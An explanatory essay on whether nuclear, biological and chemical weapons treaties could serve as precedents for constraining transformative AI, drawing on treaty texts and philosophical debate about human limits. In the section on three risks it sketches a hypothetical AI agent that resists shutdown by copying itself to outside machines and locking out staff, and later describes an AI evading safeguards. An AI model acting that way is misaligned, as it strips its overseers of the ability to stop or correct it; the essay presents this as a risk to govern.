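# Can nuclear and biological weapons treaties constrain the risks of transformative AI?

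## The treaties, and the AI risks they are asked to constrain

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons each have a treaty that nearly every state has joined. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits who may have nuclear weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban biological and chemical weapons for everyone. All three deal with technologies that people also need for electricity, medicine and industry, so some researchers treat them as precedents for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the nuclear, chemical and biological arrangements, a US-Russian arms treaty and an export-control group for lessons about AI.

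### Three treaties

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968, came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The states that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states get them. All other parties promise not to make or receive them, and accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return, the treaty protects every party's right to civilian nuclear energy and commits them all to share equipment and know-how. Article VI requires every party to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear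 disarmament, but sets no date for any result. This is weaker than a promise by the five to disarm, which is how diplomats often describe it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. States founded it in 1957, before the treaty existed, to promote nuclear energy and to keep it out of military use, and it still does both. Its system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards. The agency cannot punish anyone. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 governments, 13 of which have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action. The current example is Iran, whose referral the Arms Control Association covered in October in *IAEA Reports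 Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A month later, Iran's government still maintained that it had not suspended its commitments under the treaty, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026).

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and the ban applies equally to all parties, none of which may develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide for governments that have yet to join, puts the membership at 189. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The treaty has no inspectors and no organisation beyond a support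 unit in Geneva. Since the late 1980s the parties have instead had an agreement to submit yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine plants. The treaty's budget is so small that UNODA estimates Chad's share of the costs would be 64 dollars if it joined.

The CWC, which bans chemical weapons, opened for signature two decades later, in January 1993. It came into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel, the one UN member outside all three treaties, has signed but not ratified. The CWC's negotiators did create an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, modelled on the IAEA. Its staff make routine visits to chemical plants, investigate alleged attacks and monitor the destruction of old stocks. By July 2023 they had confirmed the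 destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. But members do not always declare everything. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that the Assad government had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports.

### Four different aims

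Several terms for this kind of work have different meanings, though people use them interchangeably. Non-proliferation means stopping a weapon from spreading to new owners while leaving the existing owners alone, at least for the time being. Disarmament means that the owners give the weapon up. Arms control covers agreed limits between states that mean to keep their weapons, such as the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow capped their long-range nuclear forces and let each other's inspectors verify the caps. Biosecurity, unlike the other three, happens mostly inside countries. It consists of the locks, licences, staff checks and screening of orders that keep dangerous organisms, and the means of making them, away from people who would use them to do harm.

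The NPT is mainly a non-proliferation treaty with a disarmament clause, while the BWC and CWC are disarmament treaties. Proposals for AI that sound alike can also have different aims. An agreement to keep the most capable systems in the hands of a few trusted states would be non-proliferation, and would cause the resentment that a two-class system brings. A universal ban on building a certain kind of system would resemble the BWC. A limit on the size of the systems each side may train would be arms control.

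### Dual use

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and hostile uses. Uranium enrichment is the standard nuclear example. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with roughly three to five per cent, and a bomb typically uses about ninety per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a state with a plant that makes reactor fuel already has much of what it would need for a weapon. The overlap is even closer in biology. A laboratory that wants to test a vaccine against anthrax has to grow anthrax bacteria, and the same equipment and skills could be used to grow them for a weapon.

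A ban on the whole technology would therefore deprive the world of reactors and vaccines, and no state would sign it. The NPT allows states to have nuclear material but subjects it to monitoring. The BWC and CWC define weapons partly by purpose. Under the OPCW's published definition, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and is held in a type and quantity that fits that use.

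AI is more broadly dual-use than either example. Enrichment has two main products, whereas a single AI model can tutor a child, look for flaws in a bank's software and help to design a protein. Its hostile uses are mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones.

### What AI can do, and three ways it could go wrong

Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Transformative AI does not require superintelligence, because a very large number of systems about as able as a good professional could transform an economy by working cheaply and around the clock.

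As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, write and run programs, look things up and correct their own mistakes over many steps, alone or in teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. None is a superintelligence, and they still fail at much ordinary professional work.

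Three risks from such systems need separate treatment, since a treaty that helps with one may do nothing for another.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Suppose a small group with some laboratory training wants to grow and release a dangerous virus. Ten years ago it would have got stuck at steps that only a specialist could explain, but now an AI model can explain them. When the BWC's parties met in Geneva in August 2026 to negotiate ways of strengthening the treaty, the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, pointed to recent reports that AI had helped to design viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the talks, records Meyer's worry that such capabilities may outpace governments' ability to prevent their misuse. Meyer also saw opportunities for medicine in the same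 advances, which makes them another example of the dual-use problem.

Racing is a problem between states. Two governments might each believe that the first to field a far more capable AI will gain a lasting military advantage. Each would prefer to test its new system for six months, but neither can tell whether the other is testing, so both cut the tests short. Both end up running systems they would have called unsafe a year earlier, even if nobody was malicious or careless.

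Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. For example, a company might put an AI agent in charge of its computer network with instructions to keep services running. The agent treats being switched off as an interruption of service, so it copies itself to machines outside the company and locks out the staff who try to intervene. Although nobody intended the harm, people eventually lose the ability to stop it.

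Governments have accepted at least part of this list. Wasil and colleagues recount that at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than twenty countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in a declaration the risks from intentional misuse and from unintentional misalignment, in which AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. In the scenarios researchers discuss, loss of control usually results from misalignment. The declaration created no duties whose fulfilment anyone could inspect.

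The older treaties address some of these risks more directly than others. Racing has the closest precedent, since ending an arms race is one of the NPT's stated aims. The treaties address misuse by private groups indirectly, because they bind states, which then have to bind their own citizens. Article IV of the BWC requires each party to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups.

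The three treaties offer hardly any precedent for loss of control over AI. Every duty in them falls on a government that holds a weapon or might acquire one, and a stored warhead does nothing until somebody decides to use it. A released pathogen is a partial exception because it spreads without orders, but it does not make plans or look for ways around a quarantine, as an AI might.

### Two questions

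None of the three treaties, which date from 1968, 1972 and 1993, mentions AI. Later meetings have not filled the gap in the nuclear case. The NPT's parties hold a review conference, usually every five years, to assess the treaty and agree on next steps. In 2026 the first draft of the closing document referred to keeping nuclear weapons under human control and to reducing the risks that emerging technologies add. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), both references were gone by the fourth revision, which kept only milder language about discussing such technologies. The conference became the third in a row to end without adopting a closing document.

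These treaties raise two questions that need separate answers. The first is what their wording already covers. The BWC bans biological agents held without a peaceful justification "whatever their origin or method of production", so a weapon made from an AI-designed virus is just as illegal as one made from anthrax. It is much less clear whether the ban also covers the AI model that helped to design the virus.

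The other question is which of the treaties' methods could be used in a new agreement written for AI. The NPT's wording doesn't cover data centres, but its system for tracking uranium might still be a useful pattern for tracking specialised AI chips. Wasil and colleagues mostly address this second question. Their main lesson is that verification is essential, meaning the collection and assessment of evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. They contrast the IAEA and the OPCW, which can inspect, with the BWC, which the Soviet Union broke by running a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

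That lesson is plausible, but five case studies cannot establish it. The treaties differ in the weapons they cover and in how much states wanted those weapons, so inspection is only one possible explanation for how well they worked. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, agrees that the BWC needs additional measures, but he also gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, even without inspectors.

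The argument from human limits raises a more general doubt about both questions, which is that a treaty can only be as good as the understanding and motivation of the people who write and keep it. Advanced AI may do things that no negotiator could foresee or inspector recognise, and controlling it may require sacrifices now that states will not make for a distant or shared benefit.

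## The argument that treaties are limited by the people who make them

The argument from human limits is easier to test when its steps stand apart:

1. A treaty works only through things that people do. They foresee a danger, define what the treaty forbids, detect breaches, keep their own promises and punish those who break theirs.
2. People do all of this within limits. Cognitive limits restrict what they can foresee, define, detect and understand. Motivational limits restrict how much they will give up now for benefits that are distant, shared or still to come.
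3. Past treaties worked, as far as they did, because the technology and the possible ways of cheating stayed within those limits.
4. Advanced AI may not stay within them.
5. Existing treaties, and new ones of the same design, may therefore fail to contain advanced AI.

This argument is a reconstruction from philosophers who were mostly writing about something other than treaties, and none of them states all five steps. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) come close to the first premise when they write that morally responsible people must control technology and political institutions if either is to handle the threats to civilisation. Their work also supplies most of the second premise. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best support for the third. The fourth has the least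 support. All three philosophers list AI among the dangers, but none of them shows that it would defeat a treaty in a way that uranium or anthrax did not.

The conclusion is also modest. It says that treaties may fail, and it covers only treaties of the existing design.

### A psychology for small groups

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, write that for nearly all of human history people lived in societies where everybody knew everybody else, and their tools affected only their surroundings in the near future. They hypothesise that human moral psychology adapted to those conditions and has changed little since, which they call a mismatch with technology that now lets people affect the whole planet for centuries. Around the middle of the last century, a few states gained the means to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that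 in this century perhaps millions of people will gain comparable power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. The worst outcome is what they call "ultimate harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.

They first made the case in 2008, in five claims that Harris (2010) quotes in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* in order to attack them. They argued that causing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good, that science lets ever smaller groups cause harm on a huge scale, and that in a large population a few people will want to do so. They also argued that no available method could improve human morals enough to prevent this, and that scientific progress is therefore, in one respect, for the worse.

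Harris calls the first claim "manifestly absurd" and points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that chances to save so many people are rare, whereas anybody with a car could drive into a crowd on any day. They add that colonists in America and Australia needed only infected blankets to spread smallpox, while the World Health Organization took ten years and a programme in every country to eradicate it. This asymmetry makes it harder for a treaty to work, because the people who uphold it have to succeed every time.

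Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, list the traits they have in mind. People care more about the near future than the distant one, and they care most for family and friends and hardly at all for strangers. One suffering child in front of them can move them as much as a million whom they know only as a number. They feel less responsible for what they let happen than for what they cause. All of these traits work against a treaty on a global danger, because a government that joins must make sacrifices today so that mostly unknown people, many of them not yet born, escape a harm that may never come. The list also includes people's readiness to repay cooperation and punish cheats, which treaties rely on.

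Persson and Savulescu apply the point to international agreements. Negotiators have had workable plans against climate change and global poverty for decades, but governments have not adopted them. Persson and Savulescu's short explanation is that people in rich and newly rich countries are not motivated enough to make sacrifices for others.

The absence of an agreement does not by itself show a weak moral sense, because even perfectly far-sighted people might stay out of a climate agreement if they expected others to benefit without contributing. And nearly every state has joined the NPT, the BWC and the CWC, although human psychology was no better when the NPT was signed in 1968 than it is now. Motivational limits seem to matter most where a treaty demands a large sacrifice for strangers. A treaty that keeps nuclear weapons from neighbouring states is different because each party gains from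 it directly.

For AI, a lot depends on who would suffer and how soon. Officials who expect a disaster within their own term of office do not need much altruism to want to prevent it. They may still delay acting, because the bias towards the near future affects people's care for themselves as well as for others.

The evidence for cognitive limits comes from elsewhere, including nuclear history. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted that their thermonuclear bomb would yield six megatons, or eight at most. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. The other contributed too, and the yield reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom compares this error with an earlier calculation by scientists in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme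 that built the first atomic bombs. They correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the error came in the Castle Bravo calculation instead.

### Moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu's remedy is moral enhancement, which chiefly means strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. They want more moral education but doubt that it will be enough, because 2,500 years of moral teaching have improved conduct far less than science has improved technology. They therefore also want research into whether drugs and genetic changes could strengthen these traits, an approach they call moral bioenhancement.

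Experiments on oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between parents and children, are not encouraging for diplomacy, which requires cooperation with outsiders. In one experiment, a player chose how much money to give a partner, who received three times that sum and decided how much to give back. Players who had inhaled oxytocin gave significantly more than those who had inhaled a placebo. But later experiments found that oxytocin increases trust within a group and can reduce cooperation with outsiders when that protects the group.

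Persson and Savulescu concede most of the difficulties. They write that moral bioenhancement is "practically impossible at present" and would have to reach hundreds of millions of people. They also describe a bootstrapping problem, in which the people deciding how to use the technology would be the same imperfect people who need it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is more pessimistic, arguing in *Better living through chemistry* that people are much more likely to use any such technology for ill than for good.

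Advocates of moral enhancement also disagree about whether it should be compulsory. Persson and Savulescu said in 2008 that it should be, if it ever became safe and effective. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, want it to be voluntary. They argue that freedom is part of what makes human survival worth having, so a state that forced enhancement on its citizens would already have done some of the harm it meant to prevent. They hope for people who think long-term and respect one another's liberty, and for a way to avoid both extinction and a totalitarian surveillance state. But the people most likely to cause harm would probably not volunteer, so if the danger comes from a tiny malicious minority, enhancing the willing majority would leave most of it in place.

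Rakić and Ćirković also write that terrorists could easily hide and move an illegal biological laboratory, unlike most nuclear weapons installations, and that the news shows how difficult non-proliferation treaties are to implement even for nuclear installations. They offer no case study, but their remark points to two separate ways a treaty can fail. Inspectors may not find the breach, as with a hidden laboratory. Or they may find and report it, as they have with Iran, and the outcome then depends on what governments are willing to do. Better detectors would help find hidden laboratories but would do little to make governments act.

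### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

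This condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no dependable mechanism solves problems between states when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

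The best-known part of the paper is a thought experiment that supports premise 3. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have started one by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and they could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit for that. The rest goes to luck, because bombs happen to require a rare material that inspectors can count, which made it possible for the NPT to work.

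The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the trend that makes such scenarios seem urgent. Hanson has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time with guns, germs, poison or hacking, and worries that extreme cases make for bad policy. This is also a fair challenge to Persson and Savulescu, whose second claim is that this trend exists. Reports that AI has helped to design new viruses do not answer the challenge, because they concern what people could do and Hanson is asking about damage. The objection does not undermine the thought experiment, which shows only that a treaty's success depends partly on facts of nature that negotiators cannot change.

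Bostrom is much less hopeful than Persson and Savulescu about improving people, because halving the number of destructive people would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with some future weapon. If the answer lies between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving their number takes about 7.5 percentage points off the risk (the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.3, divided by the four tenfold ranges). Bostrom's own figure is a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent. The prospects are better where the danger comes from a handful of governments, because it is easier to change the outlook of a few states than to convert every potential mass murderer. Two rivals with the attitudes of Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from each other.

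Bostrom thinks the general solution would be much stronger policing within states and much stronger government above them. If an authority could enforce its decisions on every state, the answer to a nuclear first-strike race "becomes trivial", because it could simply forbid the weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary. This view fits awkwardly with the argument from human limits, because ordinary people with ordinary motives could live safely under such an authority. The weakness is then in the institutions, and people might in principle repair it. But in practice, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. Bostrom also warns that a world authority could fall into the hands of a bad ideology, with nobody left outside it to show that a better way exists.

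### Reason, freedom and institutions

Harris thinks people already have the tools they need to improve their conduct. Upbringing, education and reasoning have worked before, and general improvements in human intelligence would make them more effective. Racism, for example, rests largely on false beliefs, which evidence can correct. In the past hundred years, education, public disapproval and law have reduced it dramatically without altering anyone's biology. Harris also objects to moral bioenhancement on grounds of freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes man as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that people deserve no credit for doing right if they cannot do wrong.

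Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing what is right is often not enough to make people do it, just as smokers who have read the health warnings often keep smoking. They also argue that moral enhancement would not reduce freedom, because enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most decent people do now, who already would not consider being cruel.

The dispute about freedom has little bearing on treaties, because they don't alter anyone's brain. Harris prefers measures that make an act wrong and give people "moral, legal and prudential reasons to refrain", which is a good description of what a treaty does. If Harris is right, premise 2 becomes less worrying, because each generation can understand more than the last and write what it has learnt into new rules. But the precedent, the decline of racism over a hundred years, has been slow. Reasons to refrain also don't stop people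 who don't care about them, which is why the treaties with the best records include monitoring of materials.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell agree with Persson and Savulescu that morality evolved to help small groups cooperate, but they think it is more flexible than that origin suggests. According to Persson and Savulescu, Buchanan and Powell compare people to water fleas, which grow armour only if they detect traces of a predator in the water. People likewise become hostile to outsiders when they grow up with threats such as conflict, disease or scarcity. In safer and richer societies they extend their concern further, and Buchanan and Powell cite the spread of human rights and of laws against cruelty to animals. In *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and Moral Progress*, a chapter on the proposal, they conclude that biomedical enhancement is unlikely to be necessary or effective, and they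 expect more from cultural and institutional change. They point out that the threat of punishment influences behaviour much more than oxytocin does, and that an institution can get people to treat foreigners as equals even if they feel no warmth towards them.

Persson and Savulescu have two good replies. First, official moral standards are often higher than actual conduct. European Union law requires "full regard" for the welfare of animals, while farms in the EU breed and kill them by the billion. Second, in a democracy somebody has to vote for the politicians who would create the better institutions, so the problem of motivation arises before those institutions exist. The second reply is correct, but the problem is easier to solve than it sounds. Voters and governments have to want an institution badly only long enough to found it, perhaps in the months after a frightening crisis. Once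 it has staff, a budget and legal powers, it can keep working through years when hardly anyone thinks about it.

If threats from outsiders bring out hostility, as the flea comparison suggests, two governments that fear each other's AI programmes will be least inclined to cooperate when they most need an agreement. They might still reach one, since Washington and Moscow negotiated both the NPT and the BWC as Cold War adversaries. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell say that continued progress towards a more inclusive morality is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

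An institution can also hold more knowledge than any of its members. At the IAEA, one person measures nuclear material at a plant, another compares the result with the plant's records, and a third examines satellite pictures. None of them has to understand the whole programme, and their files remain when they retire. Persson and Savulescu argue that moral competence, unlike mathematics, is mostly lost when a person dies, and that nobody can build it into a device as engineers build arithmetic into a calculator. A treaty organisation is arguably such a device, since through it inspectors born after 1968 still carry out a decision made that year. Persson and Savulescu partly concede this when they observe that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures prevent or discourage them from abusing it.

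Yet colleagues who check one another's work can't catch a mistake they all make. The team of experts behind the Castle Bravo prediction got it wrong because they shared a false assumption. An institution can therefore overcome the ignorance of individual members more easily than a blind spot shared by their whole profession.

### Why a lock need not be cleverer than the thief

Even if the first two premises are true and an AI system, or somebody using one, is far cleverer than the people who wrote a treaty, the treaty will not necessarily fail. A bank vault has no intelligence, but it keeps out very clever burglars because they cannot get through its steel door. Nuclear inspection also relies on a physical limit. A physicist more brilliant than every inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency still needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb.

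Controlling a material prevents people from making a weapon only under certain conditions. They must need the material and have no substitute for it, and its guards must be able to watch the whole supply. Bostrom calls restrictions on materials "a great way" to reduce some threats, but useless where the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries of the thought experiment. The material must also remain as hard to produce as it was. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers because a method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make a secret programme easier. Finally, the guards must not hand over the material themselves, whether because somebody has deceived, bribed or frightened them or because their government has ordered them to.

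The phrase "within those limits" in premises 3 and 4 blurs this distinction. It could mean that people understand everything a technology can do, or that they control one thing the technology requires. Past treaties never met the first standard and did not have to, since a diplomat could help write the NPT without knowing how to design a warhead. Premise 3 is also wrong about the BWC. The parties had left detection out of that treaty, so the secret Soviet programme does not show that they could not understand the biology of the day.

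Premise 4 therefore needs more precise wording: advanced AI may make the forbidden result possible without anything that inspectors control, or it may lead the people in control to give way. This version of the argument is much better, but it now depends on facts about AI, and different facts matter for misuse, racing and loss of control.

### What would have to be true of AI

AI can undermine treaties against misuse by removing an attacker's need for scarce resources, even if it cannot outthink the people who write treaties. Bostrom imagines five people with some training working for a year. If all they can produce is one bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons, civilisation probably survives, even if many groups try. If the same effort produces a germ that can kill billions from a single release, one group's success would be catastrophic, and Bostrom would expect civilisation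 to last only a few years.

At present, such a group needs supplies as well as instructions. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Premise 4 would be true of misuse if AI could tell attackers how to do without these suppliers, and if they could get a capable model that would help them. It would be false as long as they still had to order from a firm that checks its customers. A single country that failed to enforce these checks could undermine this safeguard, because attackers would order from firms there.

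Whether states race depends more on their motives than on their understanding. During the Cold War both superpowers put nuclear missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not expect to destroy in a surprise attack. By the mid-1960s each side could be reasonably sure of hitting back, so neither had much to gain by striking first. They still kept building weapons, and had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Had submarines been easy to track, a possibility Bostrom raises, each government would have had a reason to attack first, and fear alone might have started a war.

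An AI race would fit premise 4 if it resembled that second world. A lead of a few months would have to give one side an advantage that the other could never make up, and both sides would have to be unable to tell whether their rival had really paused. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that a leading developer might then have to choose between launching a superintelligent system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody who takes greater risks. If leads are short-lived, or if each side can check on the other, an AI race looks more like the missile competition that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited by treaty. Their talks took years, however, so even this milder race could be over before negotiators reached an agreement.

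In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI could literally outthink the people who wrote the treaty. Premise 4 would require an AI that pursues something its operators do not want, gets around their safeguards in a way they did not foresee, and obtains the electricity, hardware and human help it needs before anybody could stop it. Such a system would not be a party to any treaty, but a treaty could apply to the people who might build it. Until they finish, they need chips, power and money, however capable the system will be. Limits on those inputs would apply before the system exists, so the treaty's drafters would not have to outwit it.

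Somebody still has to decide when the limit should apply, which again requires foresight. Bostrom distinguishes disasters that result from a race from those that would happen even with perfect coordination, because everybody wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the dangers. The paper's example of the second kind is a physics experiment that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. A treaty can stop two governments from taking a risk that both can see, but if both examine a new AI system and wrongly judge it safe, they will approve it, and inspectors will find no violation.

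## How a treaty separates forbidden uses from permitted ones

Inspectors can report a violation only if the treaty defines one, and violations are difficult to define for a dual-use technology. Negotiators have tried three methods. The BWC and the CWC ban materials according to why someone holds them. The CWC also lists particular chemicals and requires governments to report production above set quantities. The NPT bans an object, the nuclear explosive device, but leaves most of the work leading up to it lawful.

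### Banning a purpose

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting people against attack. A vaccine institute may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria, but a large tank is illegal unless its owner can point to peaceful work that needs that much. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It names no species of microbe. Lawyers call this kind of ban a general-purpose criterion (a term unrelated to general-purpose AI) because it depends on what something is for, not on whether it appears in a list.

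The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also separates forbidden uses from permitted ones by their purpose. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Members may have such chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine, for protection against chemical weapons, for military uses that do not depend on toxicity (such as a toxic rocket fuel), and for law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on a crowd, but an army may not use it as a method of war.

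The BWC's negotiators needed to predict only that biologists would invent something, not what it would be. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman et al., 2026) states that they knew a revolution in biotechnology was coming. The paper tests the treaty's wording on DNA that companies make to order from a digital sequence, a service nobody offered in 1972. International law requires a treaty to be interpreted by the ordinary meaning of its terms in the light of its purpose, and the BWC's stated purpose is to exclude biological weapons "completely". A virus built from synthetic DNA therefore falls under the ban. At their seventh review conference, the parties likewise declared that Article I applies to all developments in the life sciences and in other relevant sciences.

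Even under a ban this broad, people can disagree about what counts as a biological agent. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. At later meetings, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the treaty does not cover insects at all (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025, *The INTENT Framework*). Software is much further than insects from the ordinary meaning of "biological agent", because it is not alive.

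The other weakness is that somebody has to prove the purpose, which Bijl and colleagues consider practically impossible. They propose instead to score laboratories from one to four on each of these observable signs: the agents they keep, the quality of their management, their care over safety, and their openness. A bad average could justify an investigation without an accusation of hostile intent. This might well uncover careless laboratories, but a competent weapons laboratory could have excellent managers and safety training, and its good scores for those would offset a bad one for openness. The scheme would work better if extreme secrecy alone were enough to prompt an investigation.

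### Listing chemicals and quantities

Governments and inspectors use the CWC's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to look, but the lists do not define what a chemical weapon is. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers those with limited civilian uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that have served as weapons or can help to make them, but that industry uses in bulk. One of them, triethanolamine, is used to make toiletries, detergents and a type of mustard gas.

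The reporting rules for Schedule 3 chemicals allow for this ordinary trade. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires governments to declare every site with plants that make more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical a year. Routine inspections apply only to sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

To write such rules, negotiators had to know which chemicals an army would want, how much of each it would need and how much industry would make anyway. They evidently doubted that they knew all of this, since governments must also list sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that appear in no schedule. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Sarin contains both phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a factory that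 can handle these elements deserves attention even if its products are harmless.

The schedules still omitted a family of nerve agents that the parties had to add later, and thresholds in tonnes are of little use against a small group that needs only a few kilograms. AI could make the lists more incomplete. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an expert group, cites the experiment as evidence that such tools can reduce the expertise needed to find dangerous chemicals. Many of these molecules may be unusable as weapons because they are unstable or very hard to make, but there are too many for a committee to list them all.

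A gap in the schedules matters less than it might, because anyone who makes an unlisted toxic molecule to poison people has still made a chemical weapon under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the gap does deprive inspectors of a warning.

### Banning an object

The NPT does not define the "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" that it forbids to most states. It also does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. States may do both as long as the work is peaceful and the IAEA can inspect the material. The treaty does not limit how far a state may enrich uranium or how much plutonium it may store, and it requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

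A government can get close to a bomb without breaking any rule. Specialists measure how close it is using breakout time, the time the government would need to get from permitted activity to the forbidden capability.

The treaty's ban on nuclear explosive devices covers every bomb design, so negotiators did not have to foresee new ones. They had to predict only that a bomb would always need uranium or plutonium that could be counted, and that prediction has held so far. The treaty has no rule to keep breakout times long as enrichment technology improves.

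In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The same devices could be used as weapons, so the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from having them for any purpose. In return, Article V promised these states the benefits of peaceful explosions, under international observation and at a price that excluded research costs. The IAEA drew up guidelines for observing the explosions, but no state ever received one under Article V. The United States gave up its programme in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union stopped in 1988. The 1996 test-ban treaty, which has still not come into force, would prohibit all nuclear explosions.

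The mistaken forecast did little harm, because Article V promised a service without making an exception to the ban. India, which never joined the NPT, called its first nuclear test in 1974 a "peaceful nuclear explosion". If the treaty had banned nuclear explosive devices only for hostile purposes, a member could have tried the same argument.

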